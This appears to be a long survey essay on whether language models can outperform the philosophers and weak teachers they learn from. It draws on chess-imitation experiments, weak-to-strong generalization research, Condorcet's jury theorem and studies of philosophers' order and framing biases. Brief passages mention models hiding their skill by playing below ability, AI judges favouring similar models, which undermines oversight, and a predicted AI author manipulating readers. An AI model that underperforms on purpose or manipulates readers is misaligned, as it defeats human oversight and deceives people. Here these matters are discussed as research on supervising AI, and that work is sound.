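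In philosophy this remedy has a limit that they discuss in general terms. A user can condition a model on observations but not on the facts behind them, so no prompt can make the model condition on an argument being sound. The observation "A proof checker accepted this" nearly guarantees that a proof is correct. "Fifty philosophers endorsed this" makes it likely only that the argument is persuasive. If philosophers share a blind spot, their endorsements are not independent, and fifty more would add little evidence.

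A model asked for text that no living person could write may also predict fiction, or something else that could plausibly exist, even if it is capable of more. Asking for philosophy from 2050 may not help. When Hubinger and colleagues asked an earlier version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. They think labelling all training texts with their true dates and sources might teach a model to make real predictions about later texts.

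Conditioning a model on extremely good work can also change which author the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 was almost certainly played by great human players but by 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a request for philosophy better than any human's could lead a model to predict an AI author. They consider this dangerous because the predicted AI might try to manipulate its readers, so they recommend asking only for what people could do, which they define as roughly what any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a period such as five years. This limit is far above the level of the best single writer, but some philosophical problems, such as free will, remain unresolved after much more than five years of work.

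A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the question of what a model trained only to predict human text can do no longer had much practical importance. It matters more for philosophy if premises 3 and 4 are true.

### What plays the part of Mars in philosophy

For philosophy, the predictor argument depends on how much something other than the authors' beliefs constrains what they write. The positions of Mars that Brahe recorded did not depend on what he believed. But a philosopher who ends a paper with "so compatibilism is true" is reporting an opinion, and a model can predict that sentence from information about the philosopher.

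Proofs are the clearest case. The contradiction in Frege's system followed from his axioms in 1893, before anyone noticed it. A model that could find such contradictions would predict the later literature better than one that couldn't. Proofs have also settled questions outside the foundations of mathematics. In the late 1960s Robert Stalnaker proposed that the probability of "if A, then B" is always the probability of B given A. In 1976 David Lewis proved that, on standard assumptions, this can hold only in trivial cases.

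Frankfurt claims in the first paragraph of his 1969 paper that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise, but he presents his counterexample, the case of Jones and Black, several pages later. Yudkowsky's list also gives the result before the working. To predict the later pages, a model that hadn't seen the example would have to find a case that fits Frankfurt's claim. Many cases might fit, so the claim narrows the search much less than "8633 =" does, and nobody can check the answer by multiplying. Training still rewards a model for coming up with an example that its earlier texts don't contain.

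Philosophy may even have an advantage over the sciences here. Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which a model learns from scientific papers up to 2010, each with its title and date, and must then write papers to fit titles from 2020. In the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a reader objected that scientific papers report facts that earlier papers don't determine, such as the properties of a newly discovered species of bacteria. Another replied that the model would still gain by correctly predicting whatever can be worked out from earlier papers. Few philosophy papers depend on new facts of this kind, so a larger share of what philosophers wrote in 2020 could in principle be worked out from work published by 2010.

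Published objections are a weaker constraint. Finding a paper's weak points helps a model predict replies to it. Referees and editors reject many poor replies, so published ones are probably better than the average reader's, and learning to predict them could make a model better at criticism than the paper's author. But the model is trained to predict the objections critics actually raised. If nobody has thought of the best objection to a paper, training will lower the probability the model gives it.

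A model can learn less from philosophers' retractions than it might seem. Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that physical facts can't be all the facts, because a scientist who knew every physical fact about colour, but had lived in a black-and-white room, would learn something new on first seeing red. He gave the argument up around the end of the 1990s. Abandoning a famous argument goes against a philosopher's own interest, so it is stronger evidence than an ordinary change of opinion. Still, many philosophers continued to think the argument works, and a model would learn from the episode only that Jackson changed sides.

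This leaves the verdicts that philosophers reach on each other's arguments. Distinguishing sound arguments from unsound ones helps a model predict these verdicts only if soundness affects them. Suppose that half of new arguments are sound, and that 70% of later authors endorse a sound argument while 50% endorse an unsound one (again, invented figures). A model that can't distinguish the two assigns every endorsement a probability of 60%, and its average loss is 0.673 per verdict. A model that distinguishes them perfectly assigns 70% for sound arguments and 50% for unsound ones, and its average loss is 0.652. The improvement is about 0.02, compared with 3.18 for factorising 8633.

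The gain would be 0.69 if philosophers endorsed every sound argument and no unsound one, and zero if their verdicts had nothing to do with soundness. So the pressure on a model to develop good judgement depends on how good philosophers' judgement already is, and it is weakest on the questions where they most need help. A model could also get some of the 0.02 gain without good judgement, by using easier clues such as the author's reputation or the journal that published the argument.

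## Experiments in which a model outperforms the teachers it imitates

The predictor argument concerns what a model could learn in principle. Whether real models become better than their teachers is partly an experimental question, and two research projects tested it. One trained chess models only on games between weak players. The other trained large language models on the answers of much smaller ones, mistakes included. In both cases the imitators outperformed their teachers, though for different reasons, and much of the later research builds on one of these designs.

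### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on the text of chess games from lichess.org, a free site where the average player rating is around 1500. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. These caps reflect large differences in skill. Under the usual rating formula, a player should score about 76% of the available points against an opponent rated 200 points lower, and about 95% against one rated 500 points lower.

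Each model was tiny for a language model, with 50 million weights, and received only pretraining. It learned to predict the next character of game records such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

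They tried temperatures from 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable continuation, up to 1.5. The models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. At 0.001 the results were:

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's approximate rating | Better than its teachers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450–1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | 1500 | No |

Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about the best writer. The model in the top row had no teacher rated above 1000 and finished about 450 points above the best of them. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, credit the idea for the study to an earlier case, the chess program Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

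To find out what low temperature changed, the researchers took positions from 100 games that the 1000-capped model played against the weakest Stockfish level, and compared the moves it would choose at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Picks Stockfish's best move | Picks one of the best three | Average chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 38.8% |
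| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 40.0% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points, and most of it came from large gains in a few positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonable moves for a while and then make a serious blunder. A model that avoids most of these blunders will beat them without any deep ideas about chess.

To explain why the third model failed to improve on its teachers, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who slips more often, whereas a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who slips more often. If so, the 1500-rated players' remaining weaknesses are things that most of them don't understand, and their games contain less disagreement for a model to exploit. The researchers found that players' moves in common positions did vary less as the rating cap rose. But that finding compares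 only three data sets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. All three models also ended up near 1500, so perhaps a network this small, playing from text alone, can't get much stronger whoever it learns from.

### Why low temperature works like a vote

In an invented example, two chess players face the same position. The first makes a good move 40% of the time and blunders with the queen the other 60%. The second also makes the good move 40% of the time, but otherwise blunders with a rook. A model trained equally on both learns the average of their habits, which is 40% for the good move and 30% for each blunder. Because the players blunder differently, the good move is the model's most likely choice, even though each player's most common move was a blunder. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40% of the time, as often as either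 teacher. This rises to 47% at a temperature of 0.5, 90% at 0.1 and 100% at 0.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *fᵢ(y|x)* be the probability that player *i* makes move *y* in position *x*, and suppose there are *k* players. A model that fits their games perfectly learns the average:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

Give every move a score for how good it is, and let *R* be a player's average score. Since the model plays like a randomly chosen player, its own average score is

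R(f) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)]

At a temperature of 1, the model's performance is an average of the players' performances, so it can't beat the best player. This is premise 2, which the paper proves as a theorem. But the paper also proves that the model beats the best player at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, it does so when it always chooses its most probable move.

The proofs assume unlimited training data, a model that can fit any pattern, and players who are all equally likely to supply the move in any position. The last condition rules out players who mostly appear in the positions they handle well. Real chess doesn't satisfy these assumptions, since most positions after about move 15 have never occurred before. The model has to treat a new position like similar ones it has learned from, and the experiment suggests that it can.

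Choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a vote among the players. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. His jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, where every voter has the same chance of being right and the voters' errors are independent. Adding voters pushes the majority's chance of being right towards 100% if each voter's chance is above 50%, and towards zero if it is below 50%. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least 51 of them are right, and so the majority is right, is about 98%.

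| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |

A majority vote depends on the independence of the voters' errors as much as on their accuracy. For example, each voter might have a 90% chance of answering a straightforward question correctly but only a 30% chance if the question contains a trap. If half the questions contain traps, each voter is right 60% of the time. But a vote of 101 of them gets almost every straightforward question right and almost every trap question wrong, so it is right only about 50% of the time. The vote does worse than a single voter because the voters tend to get the same questions wrong.

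When there are many possible answers, a vote can succeed with far fewer people who know the right one. One of the paper's theorems covers players who each know the best moves in some kinds of position and choose at random in the rest. Suppose 100 players face a position with 30 legal moves, and one knows the best move while the other 99 pick at random. On average, each wrong move gets 3.3 votes and the best move gets 4.3, so the model will find the best move given enough games. But if just two of the 99 prefer the same wrong move, that move gets about 5.2 votes and wins.

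A model can outperform even a single teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. If a player usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, a model trained on that player's games will give the best move the highest probability and play it every time at temperature 0. In philosophy, the same effect might remove an author's scattered slips, but it wouldn't have removed the flawed axiom from Frege's system, because Frege used it consistently.

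A low temperature also gives a vote only on the next piece of text. The chess models wrote one character at a time, so the vote was on characters, not whole moves. If 40% of players would push a pawn to e4 and 60% would move a knight, split evenly among three different knight moves, the most probable first character is the "N" for knight, so the model plays a move that only 20% of the players would choose. This seldom matters much in chess, where a move takes a few characters. A philosophical essay takes thousands of tokens, and choosing the most common next token at every step need not produce the most common argument, let alone the best one. Having a model write many complete answers and counting their conclusions comes closer to a real vote.

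Zhang and colleagues say that their model outperforms its teachers only by removing their errors, and that the result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with a beginner who takes the loudest suggestion from an auditorium full of 1000-rated players and plays better than any of them, though nobody in the auditorium has learned anything new about chess. The experiment therefore shows that a model can outperform the best individual it learned from, but not that it can exceed what those individuals could do collectively.

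### Training a strong model on a weak model's mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems were available to test, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future AI.

They first trained the small model on questions with correct answers, which made it a passable but unreliable teacher. The teacher then labelled a fresh set of questions, getting some wrong, and the large model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

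share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, or 0.6 of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher recovers 0, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 1.

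All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of ten million. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Ordinary training on the teacher's labels | With the best additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the largest student |
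| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest teachers; sometimes over 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student | Better results when a chain of intermediate models taught one another |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%; almost never over 20% | About 30–40%, if one could stop training at the ideal moment |

Four of the 22 language sets are about ethics, and one involves judging whether an excuse for not doing something is valid. These sets are less encouraging for philosophy than they may sound, because the people who compiled them mostly kept cases on which ordinary people agree. The worst results were in predicting preferences, which is closer to judging philosophical essays because both involve comparing long answers on several grounds at once. In chess, some students taught by very weak models did worse than before the training.

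Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to elicitation. The student has already learned a lot about the task in pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. If most of the labels are right, answering correctly may be the simplest pattern that fits them.

This makes their result weaker evidence against premise 2 than the chess study. The student outperformed the small model that labelled its questions, but it had also learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it better than anything the small model could produce. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and tried to rule it out with pictures. Their teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The students used networks that had learned from pictures without labels. The better student reached 64.2%, closing about 42%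 of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling of 74.9%. It had not learned from a better teacher, but it had learned from photographs, which, like Brahe's records of Mars, don't depend on anyone's opinions.

### When the student copies the mistakes

A student that matched its teacher's answers perfectly would repeat every mistake and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues expect this to happen if the student has unlimited labels to train on. The gains come from copying the teacher imperfectly, which is consistent with the chess models' failure to outperform their players at a temperature of 1.

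The students did copy some mistakes. In the experiments, the rate at which student and teacher agreed was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and its student gives the same answer on 80, at most 70 of those shared answers can be right, so the student must have copied at least 10 of the 30 mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy also often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required checking against the correct answers, which philosophers don't have.

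Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspected that this depends on how easy the mistakes are to predict, and ran several tests in which they controlled the kind of mistakes the teachers made.

In one test on science questions, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all its answers exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student did far better than its labels, the same effect as in chess. A student's accuracy depends on which answer it assigns the higher probability, and random errors don't change that as long as the right answer is more common. When the researchers put all the errors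 on the longest questions, the students quickly learned that pattern and copied it.

The most worrying test for philosophy made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to each question that stated the teacher's opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student kept its ability to answer the questions, but it learned to repeat the stated opinion because that was the easiest way to match the labels.

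Pretraining on philosophy makes a language model very good at predicting what people would say about free will. If human ratings contain consistent mistakes, predicting the ratings may therefore be easier than working out the answer. Burns and colleagues list the ease of imitating human errors among the main reasons their results may be too optimistic about future models.

They did find a way to reduce the copying, by training the student partly towards its own opinion. Suppose the teacher gives a statement only a 30% chance of being true, while the student considers it true. With the weight the researchers used for the largest students, the training target becomes

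0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

so the student learns to stay fairly confident despite the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the teacher's opinion was written into the question, though, it raised the share only to about 0.05. The method also relied on knowing that half of the statements were true, and it helps only if the student's own opinions are better than the teacher's. A model that had absorbed a popular mistake about free will during pretraining would become more confident in it.

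### Later work on when students surpass their teachers

Theoretical work since 2023 has made the role of disagreement more precise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* inspired a result by Moses Charikar and colleagues, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how much the student still disagrees with the teacher's labels after training on them, and ε is a leftover term that is small under favourable conditions. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. So a student gains by not fitting its teacher's mistakes. But a student that disagrees with the teacher for bad reasons has a large ε and may do worse. Such proofs also tend to assume that the student can represent the true answer, which is part of what people dispute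 about philosophy.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for how a student can avoid fitting its teacher's mistakes: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated patterns more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the errors. The paper then studies a simple case without any of these advantages, in which the number of examples the teacher labels matters. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) works out the early-stopping explanation for a simplified kind of network. The student learns the broad patterns in the teacher's answers first, and training ends before it has learned much of the finer detail, where more of the mistakes lie.

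*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because students inherit the errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. A careless teacher with scattered errors can be more useful than a careful teacher with one consistent bias. In philosophy, this would be a reason not to train a model only on the most respected authors if they belong to the same school.

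In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. In 180 training runs, with 12 pairs of models and 15 sets of questions, student models gained more from imitating a teacher on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's.

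The same study found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens the case for replacing disagreeing philosophers with a panel of AI judges. The judges also favoured models similar to themselves. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate against an answer key (51% to 41%).

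Directly imitating a weaker model can make a stronger one worse. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents a method for avoiding this that uses two weaker models, one better at the task than the other. The student learns from the difference between them, which indicates the direction of improvement, and applies that change to its own starting point instead of copying either model. One could try this with two models of unequal skill at philosophical argument, but somebody would first have to decide which was better.

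The largest reported gains came from having AI do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. They tested them on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

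One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that behaved like a judgement of which answer was better. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with this pattern. It then adjusted the student to give confident verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. None of these steps needs correct answers, so one could try this method on a pair of arguments about free will. Consistency is only a partial check, because a judge who always prefers the longer essay is also consistent.

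The agents could also submit their predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct answers, so they could see which methods to keep. Nobody could give them such scores in philosophy. Their methods didn't always work elsewhere. Of two that the researchers tried on mathematics and programming, one worked on both and the other failed on programming. When they applied another of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Still, the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 suggests that the low figures from 2023 were due more to the methods of the time than to any fixed limit on what a student can learn from a bad teacher.

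### Different mistakes, or a better answer already learned

The two original projects succeeded under different conditions. In the chess project, the teachers made different mistakes, and sampling the model at low temperature let those mistakes cancel out. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), which also covers other ways a model can surpass its teachers, gives uncorrelated errors as the condition for this one. The language experiments used only one teacher, and the student did better because it had already learned something the teacher hadn't.

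A real model's output can fail to show what the model can do, as with the imagined predictor of Frege's second volume. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess model that can play at different skill levels without changing its weights. In the positions the researchers selected, the model blunders at a low setting and finds the best move at a higher one. In chess, a user can raise the setting and check the moves with Stockfish.

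Without such a check, current elicitation methods are much less reliable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are easy in three ways: truth is the most noticeable feature that separates the answers, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built data sets that each lacked one of these advantages, then tried methods that use no correct answers and methods that train on easy questions before moving to hard ones. None did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that training on easy chess puzzles didn't improve students' performance on hard ones.

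Philosophy may lack all three advantages. The truth of a claim about free will is probably less noticeable in a text than its popularity or the fame of the philosopher who made it. Nobody knows what proportion of philosophers' claims are true, and some philosophical questions may have no definite answer.

Pooling is also harder when a question has only two answers, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism. Everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer, even if their reasons differ. In chess, a position offers about thirty moves, so weak players can make different mistakes and the best move can still get the most votes. A vote has a better chance with the individual steps of an argument, where there are many ways to go wrong. If one compatibilist misreads Frankfurt's example and another confuses two senses of "could have done otherwise", each can correct the other, and a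 model trained on both might make neither mistake. That depends on philosophers making different mistakes rather than all learning the same ones.

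## Evidence on whether philosophers' errors cancel when pooled

The chess models beat the players they were trained on because weak players blunder in different ways. For pooling to work the same way in philosophy, philosophers must favour the truth at least slightly, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires, and their mistakes must have different causes. Nobody can check either condition directly without a list of correct answers. But surveys show how philosophers divide, and experiments show whether factors unrelated to the truth shift many philosophers' judgements in the same direction.

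### How philosophers' opinions divide

The best figures come from Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, who ran an online survey in late 2020. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers, about four-fifths of them in six English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received the same 40 main questions, including these:

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
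|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism, 59% | Libertarianism, 19%; no free will, 11% |
| God | Atheism, 67% | Theism, 19% |
| Is the mind entirely physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| Moral realism (there are objective moral facts) | Accept, 62% | Reject, 26% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes, 39% | Take one box, 31% |
| What makes acts right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Duties (deontology), 32%; consequences, 31% |

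The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer. Respondents could endorse several answers, as many did on the last question. The remaining respondents gave other responses, such as a view that wasn't listed. Libertarianism here means the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. The invented figure of 60% for compatibilism is close to the real one, although only 30% chose one of the two opposing views.

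These splits limit how often philosophers can be right. On the first five questions, the average philosopher would be right about 66% of the time if the most popular answer were always correct, and 29% of the time if the least popular answer were. These figures count only people who chose a listed answer, and assume that one of those answers is correct. By the jury theorem, pooling would help in the first case and do harm in the second. The survey can't show whether philosophers tend toward the right answers or the wrong ones, and Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

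The survey contains some evidence that philosophers' errors are not independent. About 80% of respondents called themselves analytic philosophers, and more than half worked in the United States, so many of them had probably read the same books and learned from the same teachers. Their answers to different questions are also correlated. Theists are more likely to be libertarians about free will (a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and less likely to think that the mind is physical (−0.52). So if theism is false, many libertarians may share a mistake that has little to do with free will.

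Still, philosophers don't form two or three blocs. When Bourget and Chalmers looked for underlying patterns behind many answers at once, the strongest explained 12% of the variation and the next 9%. Knowing someone's views on God and the mind does little to predict whether they think a ship's name has a meaning beyond the ship it refers to. This is mildly encouraging for pooling, but people who disagree on most subjects can still make the same mistake on one.

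The low response rate probably matters less. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented, but correcting for gender and field changed few results by more than three percentage points. The figure for compatibilism hardly changed. Bourget and Chalmers could not correct for differences they had no data on, such as whether people with firm opinions are more willing to fill in a survey.

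### What specialists' agreement is worth

Giving more weight to specialists would reverse the result on some questions. Among those who chose a listed answer, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. About 77% of decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is also the majority view among other philosophers, at 54%. Bourget and Chalmers don't list a significant difference between specialists and others on free will.

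The gap over God could arise because theists are more interested in religion and so more likely to specialise in it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 philosophers are theists and 800 are atheists. If 30% of the theists and 2% of the atheists specialise in philosophy of religion, and no argument ever changes anyone's mind, the specialists are 60 theists and 16 atheists, or 79% theist. The remaining philosophers are 15% theist. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the survey's figures. Similar selection could shape the views of philosophers as a whole, if students who find the field's usual conclusions implausible tend to leave.

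The opposing view is that specialists know more. They have studied the relevant arguments more closely than their colleagues, and they know which replies have failed. Newcomb's problem supports this view better than the existence of God does, because few people can have chosen decision theory because they already favoured taking both boxes, though they may still have picked up that view from their teachers. Bourget and Chalmers think there may be a case for giving specialists extra weight where specialising changes people's views, but their data don't show whether the views or the specialising came first. Surveying students before they chose a field and again ten years later would help to settle the order, but not whether people changed their minds because of good arguments or a wish to fit in.

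*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, found that the vast majority think philosophical training contributes to moral expertise. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but agreed less on whether they are also better at judging them. This is weak evidence that they are right, since they were rating their own profession, but the distinction between analysing and judging matters.

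A language model gives specialists extra weight even if no one intends it, because specialists write most of the papers on their subject. Someone writing in a philosophy of religion journal is probably a theist, while someone who mentions God in passing in an article on the mind is probably an atheist. At a low temperature, a model continuing both articles could sound certain in each and contradict itself.

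### Verdicts that change with order and wording

Psychologists have long known that irrelevant details, such as the order of two examples, affect ordinary people's verdicts on moral cases. Some philosophers replied that trained experts would resist such effects. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence and notes that it was fairly easy to test.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of two trolley problems affects how philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judge them. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a person into its path. Philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent 54% of the time when Switch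 came first and 73% of the time when Push came first. The shift was about the same size for other academics (55% to 71%) and for people outside universities (53% to 68%). For philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% when Switch came first and 75% when Push did.

The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of the double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. When asked after the cases, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

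In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, who rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing someone or dropping them through a trapdoor. This is a moderately large effect of 0.62 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The order changed ratings of Push much less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Again, the researchers found no evidence that philosophers were less susceptible than the others.

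Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the other half, but the order effect didn't shrink. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Professors specialising in ethics called the two acts equivalent 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, although there were only 99 of them. The earlier effect on endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect did not reappear. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time after one order and 62% after the other.

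Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Half the participants read this version, and the other half read the same choice described by how many would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the options were described by how many would be saved, and 79% preferred it when they were described by how many would die. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

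A vote would make this worse. If 101 philosophers all received the "saved" wording, a majority would almost certainly choose the safe programme, and if they all received the "die" wording, a majority would almost certainly choose the gamble. At most one of these majorities can be right. Varying the wording would help. If half the voters received each version, about 55% would choose the gamble, and the near tie would correctly suggest that their opinions depended mostly on the description.

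This makes experiments on order and wording unusually informative about truth. A survey can't show who is mistaken, but if people give incompatible answers to two forms of the same question, some of those answers must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. However, the two forms may differ in meaning. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know which meaning is intended. The preference for the safe programme also weakened when the scenario came second, though its wording was the same.

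It is less clear how widespread these effects are in philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers found the trolley effect in their survey too: among those who took a side, about 89% would divert the trolley if that question came first, and 78% if the question about pushing someone came first. They also tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as those on personal identity and teletransportation, and found no significant order effects after correcting for the number of tests. They suggest that effects as strong as the trolley one may be the exception.

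Philosophers also do more than give quick verdicts on cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. If philosophers are better at arguments than at verdicts, a model has more to gain from learning how they argue than what they conclude. But many arguments depend on a verdict about a case. Frankfurt's argument, for example, works only if the reader judges that Jones is responsible.

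Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that even experts' judgements about free will varied with their personality. Extraversion in particular is linked to people's views on free will. This is a less serious problem for pooling than a framing effect, because extraverts and introverts lean in different directions and partly balance each other out in a mixed group. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) studied another bias that is less serious for pooling, in which people's verdicts depend on whether they or someone else is acting. It affected philosophers and non-philosophers about equally but in opposite directions, so a panel of both would do better than a panel of either.

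### An error that voting can't remove

A simple calculation shows what a shared error costs. Suppose that some common influence, such as a misleading example in every textbook, causes all philosophers to give the wrong answer to 30% of questions. On the other 70%, each philosopher has an independent 80% chance of being right. The expected share of questions that a majority vote gets right is

0.7 × (chance that the majority is right when nothing misleads it)

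| Number of voters | No common influence | Everyone misled on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 56% |
| 3 | 90% | 63% |
| 11 | 99% | 69% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 70% |

Pooling still raises the score from 56% to 70%, but 11 voters give nearly all of that benefit, and adding a million more would leave the score at 70%. The vote would also be unanimous on every question where the common influence misled people, so the group would seem most reliable on the questions it got wrong.

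A weaker influence can do similar damage. If the correlation between any two people's votes is ρ, an average of n votes is only as precise as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,785 philosophers in the survey would count for about ten. Nobody knows the true figure for philosophers, because measuring how far their errors overlap requires knowing which answers are errors.

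Ancient views on slavery are probably one case in which philosophers' errors did not cancel. Most Greek and Roman philosophers whose work survives accepted slavery, and Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Counting the opinions of educated Greeks would have confirmed this view. But Aristotle also mentions a minority who thought that slavery was contrary to nature and rested only on force. A system that assessed arguments instead of counting opinions could have reached the minority's conclusion.

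### Biases in models' moral verdicts

A language model might have biases that the people whose writing it learned from don't share. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, began by comparing several models' advice on 22 realistic dilemmas with that of 285 people chosen to represent the US population. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where the benefits of acting conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing. People also show this preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, but it was stronger in the models.

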